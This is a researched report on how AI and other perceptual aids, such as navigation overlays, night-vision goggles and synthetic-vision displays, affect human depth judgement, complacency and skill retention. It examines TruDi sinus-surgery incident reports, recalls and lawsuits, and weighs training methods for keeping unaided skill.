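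The KC-46 tanker is in wide use. Trevithick (2026), in *Final KC-46 Tankers Under Original Contract With Boeing Ordered By USAF*, reported in late November that Boeing had delivered 116 of a planned 188 to the Air Force, and that the Air Force would not complete a deal for 75 more until RVS 2.0 was ready. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) states that the KC-46 can refuel 26 of 27 intended aircraft types, with some restrictions on conditions and aircraft configurations.

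The KC-46 is most relevant to AI aids as a warning about errors in judging depth. Trained operators made contacts they did not notice while using a display designed for refueling. Software that estimates depth from an endoscope could mislead a surgeon in the same way. The case offers no evidence about complacency or lost skill, because the operators did not start with a reliable aid and gradually stop checking it, and the test reports do not compare their ability to refuel through a window before and after years of using the screen.

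This may change if the software takes over more of the work. AFRL says remote vision could enable autonomous refuelling, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO to Air Force* (2022) reported that the Air Force regarded RVS 2.0 as a step towards it. An operator who mostly supervises an automatic boom would get less practice guiding it by hand, and might have to take over when the picture is at its worst.

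### Depth through night-vision goggles

Night-vision goggles amplify faint light without using AI. They let a helicopter crew see terrain in the dark, but the picture usually has a single colour, less detail than daylight vision and a field of view of only about 40 degrees. The crew loses much of the ground texture and side vision that help a pilot judge height and speed.

In 1991, the flight surgeon John Crowley published a collection of aircrews' experiences with night vision devices for the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory. The misjudgements they reported most often were of sideways drift, clearance from obstacles, height above the ground and the aircraft's tilt. Some said their depth perception was disturbed when one tube of the goggles was brighter than the other.

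A difference in brightness between the two eyes' images can affect perceived depth because the visual system processes the dimmer image slightly later. If an object is moving across the view, the signal from the eye with the dimmer image corresponds to a slightly earlier position. The brain can interpret this difference in position as depth, an illusion known as the Pulfrich effect.

Crowley's collection shows what kinds of mistake occur but not how often. Crews could report only the illusions they had recognised, so a pilot who misjudged a height and never found out would not appear in the collection. The goggles also help people see better in the dark overall, and a crew without them might not see an obstacle at all. An image that AI has brightened or sharpened can likewise show more objects without giving a reliable sense of how far away they are.

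### Machines that people operate from a distance

Crane drivers at some container ports now sit in a control room and watch the load through cameras. Japanese contractors have used remotely controlled excavators at volcanic and landslide sites since the 1990s. The manufacturer Hiab has sold a system that lets a timber-truck driver operate the loading crane from the cab while wearing a video headset.

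These operators have to judge how far a hook, bucket or grapple is from something solid, much as a surgeon judges the distance between an instrument and the liver. They also can't feel the vibration and movement they would feel in the machine's cab. But a remote camera view need not involve AI. If operators work more slowly or less accurately through cameras, that is an effect of the display and does not show that they have lost any skill.

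Some underwater work uses AI to process camera images. Water absorbs red light faster than blue, and floating particles scatter light, so a camera on an underwater vehicle often produces a murky blue-green picture. In 2020, the roboticists Md Jahidul Islam, Youya Xia and Junaed Sattar published a neural network that restores colour and contrast quickly enough for use on a robot. They tested image quality and whether the enhancement helped other software detect objects and human poses. They did not test whether people became worse at reading the original images after working with enhanced ones.

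No published experiment appears to have had operators of cranes, excavators, forestry machines or underwater vehicles work for months with an AI-enhanced view and then do the same job without it. Deskilling is therefore only a possibility in this work. It would matter most for underwater vehicles, because the enhancement may fail in the murkiest water, and a pilot who had seldom practised with unprocessed images would then have to rely on them when they are hardest to read.

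Such an experiment would be easier to run than one in surgery. Researchers could have excavator operators dig a trench beside a buried pipe, or crane drivers stack empty containers, and record every contact without putting a patient at risk. For comparison, they would need operators who had used the same cameras without AI, because working remotely is a skill that people gain with practice and can lose without it.

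### When guidance on a display hides something outside

A synthetic-vision display shows a pilot a computer-drawn picture of the terrain and runway, based on a map database and the aircraft's measured position. Many versions also draw a path or tunnel for the pilot to follow. The picture stays clear in fog, but it can't show a vehicle on the runway or a new tower missing from the database. A surgeon who navigates by an earlier scan has a similar problem when the anatomy has changed since.

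In 2009, the psychologists Christopher Wickens and Amy Alexander analysed simulator experiments in which pilots using these displays encountered unexpected events. Some pilots missed hazards that were visible through the window but absent from the display. Wickens and Alexander call this attentional tunnelling, which means focusing on one source of information or task for longer than is sensible, given what a person could miss elsewhere.

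The display can make pilots more likely to miss unexpected events even as it helps them fly well. Following the drawn path gives them continuous feedback and rewards attention to the screen, while the view outside rarely contains anything new. These experiments can measure the effect only roughly, because each pilot can be surprised just once or twice. The results are consistent with the surgical experiment in which people with an overlay steered more accurately but were less likely to notice a loose screw.

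In a 1999 experiment, Wickens, Michelle Yeh and a third researcher had people search a scene for military targets using either a helmet-mounted or a hand-held display. Cues that pointed out targets helped people find the ones they expected but drew attention away from unexpected ones.

Yeh and Wickens followed this in 2001 with a simulated unmanned aircraft. They varied the realism of the terrain and the reliability of the cues, which were right either always or about three-quarters of the time. With cues, people again found expected targets more easily but were more likely to overlook a more important target they didn't expect. They trusted the cues less after encountering errors, but more realistic imagery seemed to make them rely on the cues more.

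Surgeons might trust a vessel blended smoothly into the live picture more than a crude outline based on the same faulty registration, even though realism does not make a cue more accurate. This is still a guess, because Yeh and Wickens tested target search in simulated terrain.

### What airline pilots kept and what they lost

These experiments all concern what people do while a display is on. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner, Richard Geven and colleagues tested what people can still do after years of relying on automation. That automation did not use AI, and it flew and navigated the aircraft rather than interpreting a camera image.

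Researchers asked 16 airline pilots to fly routine and unusual situations in a Boeing 747-400 simulator, with different amounts of automation switched on. They graded the pilots' flying and asked them at intervals what they were thinking about. With the automation off, the pilots controlled the aircraft and scanned their instruments reasonably well, even when they said they seldom practised.

The pilots had more frequent and more serious problems with the thinking that manual flight requires, including keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising a failed instrument. Those whose minds wandered more from the flight while the automation was on tended to do worse at these tasks.

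This result complicates the common assumption that perceptual and manual skills fade first. The pilots had learned to scan instruments and control an aircraft through long practice earlier in their careers, and those skills seem to have lasted. Keeping a mental picture of the flight may require more regular practice, or automation may have replaced more of that work.

The study does not establish which skill declined first, because Casner and colleagues had no scores from before the pilots began using automation and no comparison group of similar pilots who had never used it. Some of the pilots tested may always have found navigation without a map harder than holding a course. The link with mind-wandering rests on 16 people, and pilots who were worse at these tasks might have found it harder to stay involved in the flight.

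Instrument scanning is also easier than many medical perception tasks, because a pilot knows where each dial is and what a normal reading looks like. The pilots' results therefore don't show that doctors keep their skill at recognizing polyps after years of using CADe.

They do suggest that tests of unaided skill should cover more than recognition. A colonoscopist might still identify every polyp in a set of video clips but have got worse at remembering which folds of the bowel they have inspected. A surgeon might recognise a carotid artery at once but be slow to realise that the navigation system's picture no longer matches the patient.

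## What incident reports and lawsuits show

When a patient is harmed in an operation that involved an aid, investigators have to work out whether the aid was wrong, the surgeon failed to check it, or the surgeon could no longer manage without it. More than one can be true of the same injury. The public record seldom contains enough information to tell, even for the TruDi Navigation System, which has drawn more attention than most aids.

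### What TruDi's machine learning did

Ear, nose and throat surgeons use TruDi in sinus operations, close to the eyes, the brain and the carotid arteries. TruDi locates instruments magnetically and shows their tips on a CT scan made before the operation, so it depends on registration like any other navigation system. A clearance document for an early version, hosted by Innolitics, describes tests in which engineers compared the magnetic positions with those of a highly accurate robot. They also tested the whole procedure, from registration to navigation, in a simulated operation.

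In 2021, TruDi's supplier Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning to the product. *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by Tuoi Tre News, describes the addition and its aftermath. According to a company post that Reuters quotes, the software identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates "the shortest, valid path between two points" chosen by the surgeon.

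As the company describes it, the machine learning labels the scan and plans a route, and the magnetic tracking locates the instrument. A wrong label could mislead a surgeon, for instance by sending the planned route through the wrong passage, but the instrument tip could also appear in the wrong place when every label was correct. The public descriptions are too brief to rule out other uses of machine learning in the system. FDA (2023), the US Food and Drug Administration's clearance of a later version, mentions no training data, so outsiders can't learn from it how accurate the labels are.

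### More reports after the AI arrived

Reuters found that in the roughly three years TruDi was on sale before AI was added, the FDA received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Since then, it has received unconfirmed reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events, with at least ten people injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of the injury reports allege that the system misinformed surgeons about where their instruments were. Reportedly, fluid from around the brain leaked from one patient's nose, another patient had a puncture in the base of the skull, and two had strokes after damage to a major artery.

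Reports rose from fewer than three a year to about 25, but nobody has published the number of operations, so it isn't known whether reports per operation also rose. Suppose surgeons used TruDi 2,000 times a year before the AI was added and 20,000 times a year afterwards. The eight early reports would then come from 6,000 operations and the 100 later ones from about 80,000, which is roughly 1.3 per thousand in both periods. If use had only doubled, to 4,000 operations a year, the later rate would be 6.3 per thousand, nearly five times the earlier one.

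The way reports reach the FDA adds to the uncertainty. Manufacturers, importers and hospitals must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to a database called MAUDE, and doctors and patients may do so voluntarily. The FDA sometimes gets several reports of one incident, and it warns that reports often lack detail and can't by themselves establish blame. *Device and Patient-Related Complications of Renal Denervation for Uncontrolled Hypertension*, a study of a different device, notes that many events go unreported and that publicity can prompt reports nobody would otherwise have filed. A lawsuit or an announcement about AI could plausibly prompt such reports.

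Such reports about navigation systems also appeared well before TruDi had AI. *Image-Guided Surgical Device Failures in Functional Endoscopic Sinus Surgery* (2022) covers 1,873 reports on navigation in sinus surgery from 2016 to 2020. Imprecision was the most common malfunction, at 21.1%, and 55 reports (2.9%) involved harm to a patient. About one in ten of TruDi's later reports involves an injury, but this higher share may reflect reporting habits as much as safety, because a manufacturer that reports every screen that fails to start will have a low share of injuries.

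*Adverse Events Associated With Image-Guided Sinus Navigation in Endoscopic Sinus Surgery* (2022) analysed 1,565 reports from a partly overlapping period, 2018 to 2022. They included 427 cases of imprecision and 14 leaks of brain fluid. The odds of a leak were 16.5 times as high with imprecision as with other device problems (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 74). Some difference is expected, because the other problems include systems that won't switch on, which can't show an instrument in the wrong place. A surgeon who has just caused a leak also has more reason to examine the navigation and report a fault.

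Surgeons were more likely to abandon the navigation when it was imprecise than when it had another fault, and to do so they must have noticed the imprecision. A surgeon who never notices a displaced instrument tip and by luck injures nothing has nothing to report. The database therefore holds mostly errors that someone caught or that hurt someone, and few of the harmless, unnoticed errors that would reveal the most about complacency.

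### Five recalls, all for accuracy

Regulatory records give firmer evidence that TruDi could show an instrument in the wrong place. Its suppliers have recalled equipment over accuracy at least five times.

| Recall began | Equipment | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | Three lots of suction instruments | Poor calibration, so the screen showed the tip's orientation wrongly |
| November 2021 | 1,543 suction instruments | Wrong calibration |
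| September 2023 | 141 units of the system, when used with certain curettes (scraping instruments) | Displayed tip not where the real one was |
| July 2024 | 265 suction instruments | Wrong calibration, with the same effect |
| October 2025 | 1,198 instrument adapters | Some combinations with the patient tracker might not meet the accuracy specification |

The 2019 recall, listed in RecallCheck's *TruDi NAV Suction*, came before the AI. Three of the others concern how hardware was calibrated or combined, according to RegDataLab's *Z-0415-2022 Class II Ongoing* (2021), *Z-2507-2024 Class II Ongoing* (2024) and *Z-0420-2026 Class II Ongoing* (2025). Only the 2023 recall involves software. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) gives the cause as a "Software Design Change" and doesn't mention AI. Hospitals were asked to stop using the curettes with the system until they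 had installed a corrected version.

So the aid was sometimes wrong, at least once because of its software, but none of these records lists the machine learning as a cause. The FDA does not seem to have taken any action afterward directed specifically at TruDi's AI.

All five faults could be silent failures. Acclarent was relying on surgeons to check for errors. In the November 2021 notice, the company warned of possible damage to the carotid artery if the surgeon "does not detect the accuracy error".

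The FDA had given advice on such checks in 2017, after navigation errors in several companies' systems led to deaths and serious injuries. MassDevice quotes the agency as believing that many factors contributed and that no particular system carried greater risk. The American Society of Anesthesiologists (2017) passed on the FDA's recommendations that surgeons repeatedly check the display against a known landmark during an operation and not rely on a system that still seems inaccurate after troubleshooting.

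Even a surgeon who checks carefully could miss a miscalibrated suction instrument by testing with a different instrument. A correctly calibrated pointer would show a perfect match, but the suction tip would still appear in the wrong place when the surgeon picked it up.

### Two strokes in Texas

Two women who had strokes after sinus operations in the Fort Worth area have sued Acclarent. The same surgeon operated on both, using TruDi while he widened a sinus opening with a small balloon. Erin Ralph had her operation in June 2022. She alleges that the system "misled and misdirected" the surgeon, that a carotid artery was injured and that the resulting clot caused her stroke. Surgeons later removed part of her skull to give her brain room to swell. Donna Fernihough had her operation on 19 May 2023, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1528*. She alleges that a carotid artery "blew"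 during the operation and that she had a stroke the same day.

Fernihough also alleges that Acclarent wanted AI partly for marketing, that the surgeon had warned the company of unresolved problems, and that the company set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Reuters could not verify the allegations in either suit or establish whether the surgeon gave such a warning. The 80% figure is hard to interpret without knowing what it measured. A sinus outline with 80% of its area correct may be quite usable, but software that picks the right passage in only 80% of patients is dangerous.

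Acclarent denies the allegations and says it only distributed TruDi and did not design or make it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says there is no credible evidence that the system or its AI caused any of the alleged injuries. In its view, the FDA reports show only that a TruDi was in use when something went wrong. The surgeon is also an interested witness, since Acclarent paid him more than $550,000 in consulting fees between 2014 and 2024, at least $135,000 of it related to TruDi.

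Both suits were still in progress in February 2026. The only published ruling in either dispute appears to be a procedural one, which the Texas appeals court in Fort Worth issued before Ralph sued the company. *In Re Acclarent, Inc. v. the State of Texas* (Walker, 2024) explains that Ralph wanted to question an Acclarent representative under oath to find out whether she had a case. She thought that the surgeon or the doctor monitoring her nerves during the operation might have been negligent, or that the device, particularly its AI, might have been defective. A trial judge allowed the questioning, but the appeals court overturned that order because Ralph had not shown that the benefit of questioning the company before suing outweighed the burden on it. The court did not decide whether the device was defective.

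The opinion also shows that, two years after the operation, Ralph's lawyers were still trying to find out who had supplied the AI and whether anyone had made sure that it was not "making predictive guesses about the anatomy". Acclarent offered a written statement naming the supplier.

The most suggestive evidence comes from Ralph's lawyer, who says the surgeon's own records show that he had no idea he was near the carotid artery in either operation. A court's protective order covers those records. If the lawyer is right, TruDi may have shown the instrument at a safe distance from the artery. But the surgeon would have written the same thing if the display had been correct and he had misread it or was looking elsewhere. Surgeons also lose their bearings without navigation, as most of those in the bile duct study did.

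Proof that the display was wrong would not establish that the AI was responsible, since calibration or registration problems can cause the same error. It would also not show whether the surgeon failed to check the display. That depends on whether he tested its accuracy near the artery, with which instrument and how long before the injury, and neither the opinion nor Reuters' account includes these details. The two sources also contain no information about how well he operated without navigation, so the cases are not evidence of deskilling.

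A later ruling in Mississippi was also about pleading. In July 2026, a federal judge dismissed some claims against the maker of a different surgical navigation robot but let the injured man amend his complaint, according to Mealey's *Miss. Federal Judge Trims Claims Against Surgical Robot Maker But Allows Amendment* (2026). Lawsuits can uncover logs and other records, but many settle before anyone publishes those records. No national safety investigator appears to have published findings on either Texas stroke.

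### Reports on AI devices in general

Reuters also found that the FDA received at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 about products on its list of 1,357 devices that use AI. At least 115 of them, about 8%, mention problems with software, algorithms or programming. Some of the other reports may also have involved the AI, because a surgeon who finds an instrument in the wrong place may not know which component failed.

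*Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024) analyzed 429 reports by cause. The AI might have contributed to the reported problem in 108 of them (25.2%), and another 148 (34.5%) contained too little information to tell. The true share involving the AI could therefore be anywhere from almost none to about 60%.

The total also depends heavily on a few products. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, examined 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Of these, 594 involved either a machine that identifies bacteria or a blood-glucose monitor, neither of which has much to do with surgery or reading scans. None of the reports recorded where the event took place, 32% had no date, and 73% did not record whether the reporter was a health professional, compared with 43% for medical devices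 in general.

Babic and colleagues also read some of the descriptions and found that the official categories could be badly wrong. The only two reports classed as deaths concerned users of the glucose monitor whose families had not linked the death to the device. In a case classed as an injury, a heart scan analysis had wrongly come back negative, but the software was working and the manufacturer traced the error to an analyst.

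Manufacturers' investigations can reduce the counts further. At least 16 reports alleged that Medtronic's implanted heart monitors, which analyse heart rhythm rather than images, failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic told Reuters that it reviewed all 16 and found only one missed event. The company has an interest in that conclusion and declined to explain every case fully, and nobody else can check the finding without its data.

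One report alleges that Sonio Detect, which analyses ultrasound scans in pregnancy, mislabelled parts of the fetus. It mentions no harm, and Samsung Medison, which owns the manufacturer, says the report does not indicate a safety issue. If the allegation is true, somebody was checking the software's labels well enough to notice the mistakes.

How people use a device may matter more in the harmful cases. Macquarie University's *AI-enabled medical devices raise safety concerns* describes a study of 266 reports. Of these, 82% involved problems acquiring the data the AI needed, and only 11% involved the device itself, including its algorithms. Human factors made up a larger share of the events that harmed patients. But only 16% of the reports, about 43, involved harm, and "human factors" can cover anything from a badly positioned patient to blind trust in a result.

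### What recalls add

A recall at least means that a company or the FDA accepted that something needed correcting. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) linked 182 recalls to 60 of 950 AI devices. It counted every pairing of a recall number with a device, so one fault in a family of products could count several times. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of the 182.

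One study found that 43.4% of recalls of AI devices came within a year of the device's clearance, about double the figure for all devices cleared by the same route. That is a share of recalls, and only 3.4% of the AI devices had a recall in their first year. Timing may explain part of the difference, because many AI devices were new when the study ended in November 2024. A device cleared in early 2024 could only have had a recall within its first year.

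Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for year of clearance, specialty and company type. Better testing might have caught the faults, or companies that skip validation may be less careful in other ways.

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, examined 903 devices, 43 of which had been recalled, and noted the kinds of problems reported for each. Among the recalled devices, the most common were usage problems, meaning that people had not used the device as the manufacturer expected. These affected 12 of the 43 devices, while software problems affected 11 and wrong or unexpected output affected 10.

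Ren and colleagues conclude that use-related problems triggered recalls most often. Their data don't quite show this, because a device could have several kinds of reported problem, and the analysis did not establish which one led to the recall. The usage category is also too broad to show complacency, since it could include both a surgeon who skipped an accuracy check and one who plugged in the wrong cable.

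### What an investigation should record

Hospitals could collect much better evidence than these databases contain, provided that they save it straight after the event.

| What to record | What it could help establish |
|---|---|
| The display and the endoscope's view, with times, software version and the functions switched on | What the surgeon could see, and whether the AI was in use |
| Tracking and registration data, and a scan showing where the injury is | How far the displayed tip was from the real one |
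| Every independent check, with the landmark, the instrument and the result | Whether anyone tested the aid, and whether the test could have revealed the fault |
| The moment of doubt: when anyone first suspected a problem, and what they did next | Whether people noticed a conflict and carried on |
| How the aid had performed in the surgeon's earlier operations | Whether a long run without faults had given the surgeon a reason to check less |
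| Recent operations without the aid, and whether the surgeon trained with it | Whether the surgeon could still manage unaided, or had ever learned to |

Suppose the log shows the tip 9 mm from the carotid artery when a later scan and the video place it in the artery wall. The display was wrong by about 9 mm. If the surgeon had touched a nearby landmark with the same instrument ten minutes earlier and found a good match, the display was wrong despite a proper check. If nobody had checked it since the operation began an hour earlier, the display was both wrong and unchecked. If the log instead shows the tip touching the artery, the display was right, and investigators should ask why the surgeon didn't see it or didn't act on it.

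Before anyone involved watches the recording, investigators should ask them whether and when they had doubts during the operation. Once people know where the artery was, they may sincerely remember having been uneasy even if they were not.

Lost skill is the hardest to establish from an accident. A surgeon who has just injured a patient may refuse a test without the aid for legal reasons, or do badly in it because of stress. Operations in which the navigation plainly stopped working would be more useful. The study of reports from 2018 to 2022 includes 512 in which the system did not function. If investigators recorded how the patient did and whether the surgeon finished the operation unaided, called a colleague or stopped, they could compare surgeons who normally use navigation with those who seldom do. Stopping would not prove a loss of skill, since it may be the safest choice in a difficult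 case.

*Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* (Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues, 2026), a white paper for a society of endoscopic surgeons, explains that a court can find a surgeon negligent for following advice that a reasonably careful surgeon would have recognised as wrong. Developers can be liable for a defective design or a missing warning, and hospitals for poor vetting or maintenance. Each therefore has a reason to emphasise the others' part in an injury. The white paper recommends that hospitals set up committees to oversee AI, plan how to respond to incidents and audit the systems' performance regularly. Such a committee could secure the systems' logs before a legal dispute begins.

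The hospital should also collect the same records from a sample of operations in which nothing went wrong. Suppose that in eight of ten injuries the surgeon had made no accuracy check in the previous half hour. If the same was true of 80% of uneventful operations, the surgeons whose patients were harmed were no less careful about checking than their colleagues. A check might still have prevented some of the injuries, and the hospital would have learned that surgeons seldom made one.

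## Ways to keep unaided skill, and how well they are tested

Practising without an aid takes time, and in a clinic it can mean examining some patients less thoroughly. Before introducing such practice, a hospital has to decide which skills its staff could safely lose.

### Which skills could lapse

Medicine has given up skills before. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) quotes Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at the MetroHealth System in Ohio, who once worried that young surgeons trained in laparoscopic and robotic methods would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, he said, "they don't need to open the belly", because surgeons can now handle many of those complications with the newer techniques. Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, takes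 a similar view in AAMCNews' *Could using AI erode a doctor's ability to think?*, saying that he can no longer read a map and doesn't mind.

Chehade gave no complication figures, and surgeons still convert some keyhole operations to open ones, for instance to control heavy bleeding. His example also depends on having another way to fix the problem. When the coloured outline of an artery disappears from a monitor, the surgeon may have only the plain video and the old skill to fall back on.

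Unaided skill matters more as a backup when the work can't wait. A radiologist whose software crashes can usually leave a routine scan until the afternoon. A surgeon who has exposed the bone beside a carotid artery may be able to stop or call a colleague, but can't leave the patient there until a technician comes. Wachter makes the same exception to his point about maps, saying that doctors need to maintain their skills because AI tools are not always available.

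Someone has to notice when an aid is wrong, even if it never switches off. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) reports the argument of two physicians, Parsons and Rodman, that doctors must remain accountable for treatment decisions even where AI diagnoses better than they do. That would be hard for doctors who could no longer read the image, because they could still weigh the patient's circumstances but couldn't tell that a label was on the wrong vessel.

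Better aids complicate this argument, because a person who overrules a very accurate aid will usually be wrong. Suppose an aid answers a yes-or-no question wrongly in one case in 200, a doctor alone is wrong in one case in 20, and their errors are unrelated. They disagree in about 5.5% of cases, and the aid is right in 91% of those. Disagreement is therefore a poor reason to overrule the aid but a good reason to get another view or test. A doctor who investigates every disagreement catches one aid error for every 11 or 12 investigations. If the doctor's error rate rises to one in five, only one investigation in 51 catches an aid error, and few people would keep investigating at that rate.

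The case for keeping a perceptual skill is therefore strongest where the aid can fail without any sign, the harm is severe and there is little time. It is weaker where another method, such as ultrasound or a laboratory test, would reveal the error.

### Judging first, and asking for the overlay

The easiest way to keep people practising is to withhold the aid's answer until they have given their own. Vaishya and Vaish recommend this order for trainee orthopaedic surgeons in *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* (2026). The trainee forms an assessment, sees the AI's recommendation, compares the two and defends a final decision. A trainee who sees the recommendation first may become good at checking answers without learning to produce them.

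The main drawback is time, since the doctor does the whole job before getting any help. The order also suits still images better than live video. A polyp may be on a colonoscopist's screen for a few seconds, so it would be impractical to pause and record an opinion before each box appears.

In 2021, the computer scientists Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested ways of delaying an AI's answer. They had 199 people make choices about photographs of meals with a simulated AI. Some had to decide before seeing its suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. With the three designs combined, people followed wrong suggestions less often than when they immediately saw a suggestion with an explanation. They still followed some wrong suggestions, and they rated the most helpful designs worst, so busy doctors may switch such a feature off.

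Following fewer wrong suggestions doesn't show that people retain or gain any skill. Gajos and Lena Mamykina measured learning in three experiments on nutrition choices, published in 2022. People who saw a recommendation with an explanation made better decisions but showed no measurable learning, whether they saw it before deciding or after making an initial decision. Only those who received an explanation without a recommendation, and so had to work out the answer themselves, made better decisions and also learned. The experiments were short and did not involve recognising tissue, but they directly tested the claim that judging first builds skill and did not support it.

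Having people examine an image before they see the computer's marks does not guarantee a careful first look. In the mammogram experiment by Du-Crow and colleagues, people who knew that marks were coming looked at less of the image beforehand. Requiring them to record where they had looked, or what they had found, might have reduced this problem, but it would have taken even more time.

An overlay that appears only on request leaves the surgeon looking at ordinary tissue for most of the operation. The pituitary surgeons who turned outlines on with a foot pedal used this kind of overlay. In the model-head experiment, people with an on-request overlay noticed the clip no more often than people with a wire-mesh overlay that was always on. However, the surgeons in the gallbladder simulation did better with guidance they could ignore.

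An on-demand overlay is unlikely to catch confident mistakes, because people ask for help when they are unsure. Three-quarters of the surgeons in the bile duct study finished the operation without suspecting an injury, and a surgeon who feels certain of having found the cystic duct has no reason to press the pedal. A hospital could instead show the overlay at fixed moments, such as just before anyone cuts a duct, after the surgeon has said aloud which structure is which. Surgeons would then make their own judgement first and have it checked even when they had no doubts. A randomised trial could compare this approach with a permanent overlay and then test both groups with the overlay off.

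### Showing how sure the aid is

An aid can also display its uncertainty, as a percentage or a fainter outline, so that people know where to check. In an experiment published in 2006, John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter gave 30 flight instructors a simulated aid that advised them on ice building up on the aircraft. Some saw a continually updated display of the aid's confidence, and the others knew only its overall reliability. The first group stalled significantly less often and were more likely to change course of action when their first response didn't work.

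Showing a confidence score helps only if the score is calibrated. Of 1,000 outlines shown at 90% confidence, about 100 should be wrong. If 300 are wrong, the score makes matters worse by discouraging people from checking. Even a well-calibrated score can't help people notice an artery that the network has missed.

Ong, Merle and colleagues (2026) warn in *Flight rules for clinical AI* that explanations of why the aid reached its answer can also lead to unwarranted trust if they are overly detailed or poorly calibrated. They would judge an explanation by whether it helps a clinician work with the system and know when to stop using it.

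Displaying uncertainty mainly counters automation bias, and it could either help or harm skill. A surgeon who examines the tissue closely wherever the outline is faint gets practice on the hard cases, but may stop examining those where the system shows high confidence. McGuirl and Sarter did not test how well their pilots performed without the aid after using it.

### Working without the aid on purpose

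If skill fades through lack of practice, regular practice should preserve it. Ong and colleagues, who include eye doctors at Moorfields and University College London and flight-safety staff at Lufthansa, suggest that hospitals consider setting a minimum amount of unaided work for practising clinicians. They would also use these unaided cases as a baseline for detecting any decline in the clinician's or the software's performance.

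In a 1996 laboratory test of breaks from automation, Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy had people fly a simulation while automation monitored the engine instruments. Some participants took over the monitoring for ten minutes midway through the second of three half-hour sessions. They later noticed significantly more of the automation's failures than those who never took over. Because the experiment measured how well people supervised the automation, it is evidence that such breaks reduce complacency, but it provides little evidence about lasting skill.

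The colonoscopy studies come closer to testing unaided practice, because doctors in Poland and Japan kept doing many examinations without AI. At the Polish centres, 47% of the examinations after the software arrived were unaided. If AI caused the fall in these doctors' unaided detection, doing almost half their examinations without it did not prevent it. The Japanese doctors showed no decline. Neither study compared different amounts of unaided practice, so there is no evidence on whether a quota of 10% or 50% would be enough.

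Working unaided also means missing some adenomas that the software would have helped to find. A colonoscopist who does 500 examinations a year might leave CADe off for 50 of them. If the software adds 8 percentage points to the ADR, as in the pooled randomised trials, about four fewer patients a year will have an adenoma found. If this practice prevents a 6-point fall in the colonoscopist's unaided ADR, and the software is out of action for ten examinations a year, it will lead to an adenoma being found in an average of 0.6 more patients a year during those breakdowns. That benefit alone does not make up for the adenomas missed in the 50 unaided examinations.

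The quota could produce a small net gain if the doctor's own skill also matters while the software is running. One extra percentage point in the detection rate across the other 440 examinations would add 4.4 patients a year, slightly more than the quota loses. Nobody has established whether unaided skill adds that much to aided performance in colonoscopy. Practice on recorded videos avoids this trade-off because it takes only the doctor's time, but it doesn't exercise the skill of steering the instrument.

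Ong and colleagues suggest that teaching hospitals might restrict AI until trainees reach basic competence. This follows the reasoning behind the guidance hypothesis, but in the small Polish comparison of newly trained doctors, those who had trained with CADe were better at unaided detection. Trainees would also find fewer adenomas while working without CADe. A compromise would be to let the trainee inspect each stretch of bowel unaided while the supervisor watches the CADe boxes on a second screen and points out anything missed before they move on.

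### Practising with an aid that fails

Airlines make pilots rehearse failures. According to Ong and colleagues, the European Union requires 48 hours of simulator training every three years, though details vary by jurisdiction. Ong and colleagues propose similar exercises for clinicians, who would work with an AI that goes wrong and then discuss when they should have questioned it. Where AI use has become routine, they also propose unannounced "surprise breaks" to see whether people can work safely without it.

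A surprise break, in which the overlay disappears without warning, tests whether the surgeon can carry on without it. Because everyone notices the loss, it doesn't test whether anyone was checking the overlay's accuracy. That requires a planted error, such as moving the overlay four millimetres. A hospital that ran only surprise breaks could conclude that its surgeons were well prepared even if some would follow a displaced outline into an artery.

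In 2008, Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey tested training with planted errors. Twenty-four people learned to run a simulated process-control system with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who were given some wrong diagnoses during training later checked more of the underlying information before accepting the aid's advice, though still not everything they should have. The training reduced complacency, but the experiment was small and did not test how long the effect lasted.

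Airport security software inserts pictures of weapons into the X-rays of real bags and tells the screener afterwards that the weapon was a test. A radiology department could likewise add old mammograms to the day's list, using cancers that its software had failed to mark. If the software were wrong in one case in 200, planting an error in one case in 50 would reduce the chance of meeting no errors in 100 cases from 61% to about 8%. Radiologists would get regular reminders to look for themselves and immediate feedback when they hadn't.

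Planting errors requires two extra readings in every 100 and may cause some undeserved distrust. Too many planted errors would teach readers that the aid is much worse than it is, so they might dismiss correct marks. Nobody could justify deliberately moving an outline during live surgery, so surgeons could be tested this way only on simulators and recordings.

### Checking a position against a landmark

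Surgeons can detect a navigation error by touching a known landmark and comparing its position with the scan. This also requires them to identify some anatomy by eye, which may give them a little practice.

The errors a check can detect depend on the landmark chosen. Suppose the registration has rotated by 3 degrees. A landmark 20 mm from the axis of rotation will appear about 1 mm out of place, which a surgeon could easily accept, but a target 80 mm from the axis will be off by about 4 mm. A good match is therefore evidence of accuracy mainly for structures close to the landmark.

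If an error can arise at any moment, checks every 30 minutes leave it undetected for 15 minutes on average, provided the check can reveal it. Checks every ten minutes would cut that average to five minutes, and at 20 seconds each, the 12 checks would add four minutes to a two-hour operation. That time would probably be better spent on a check immediately before each dangerous step, such as drilling, when a recent check is most valuable.

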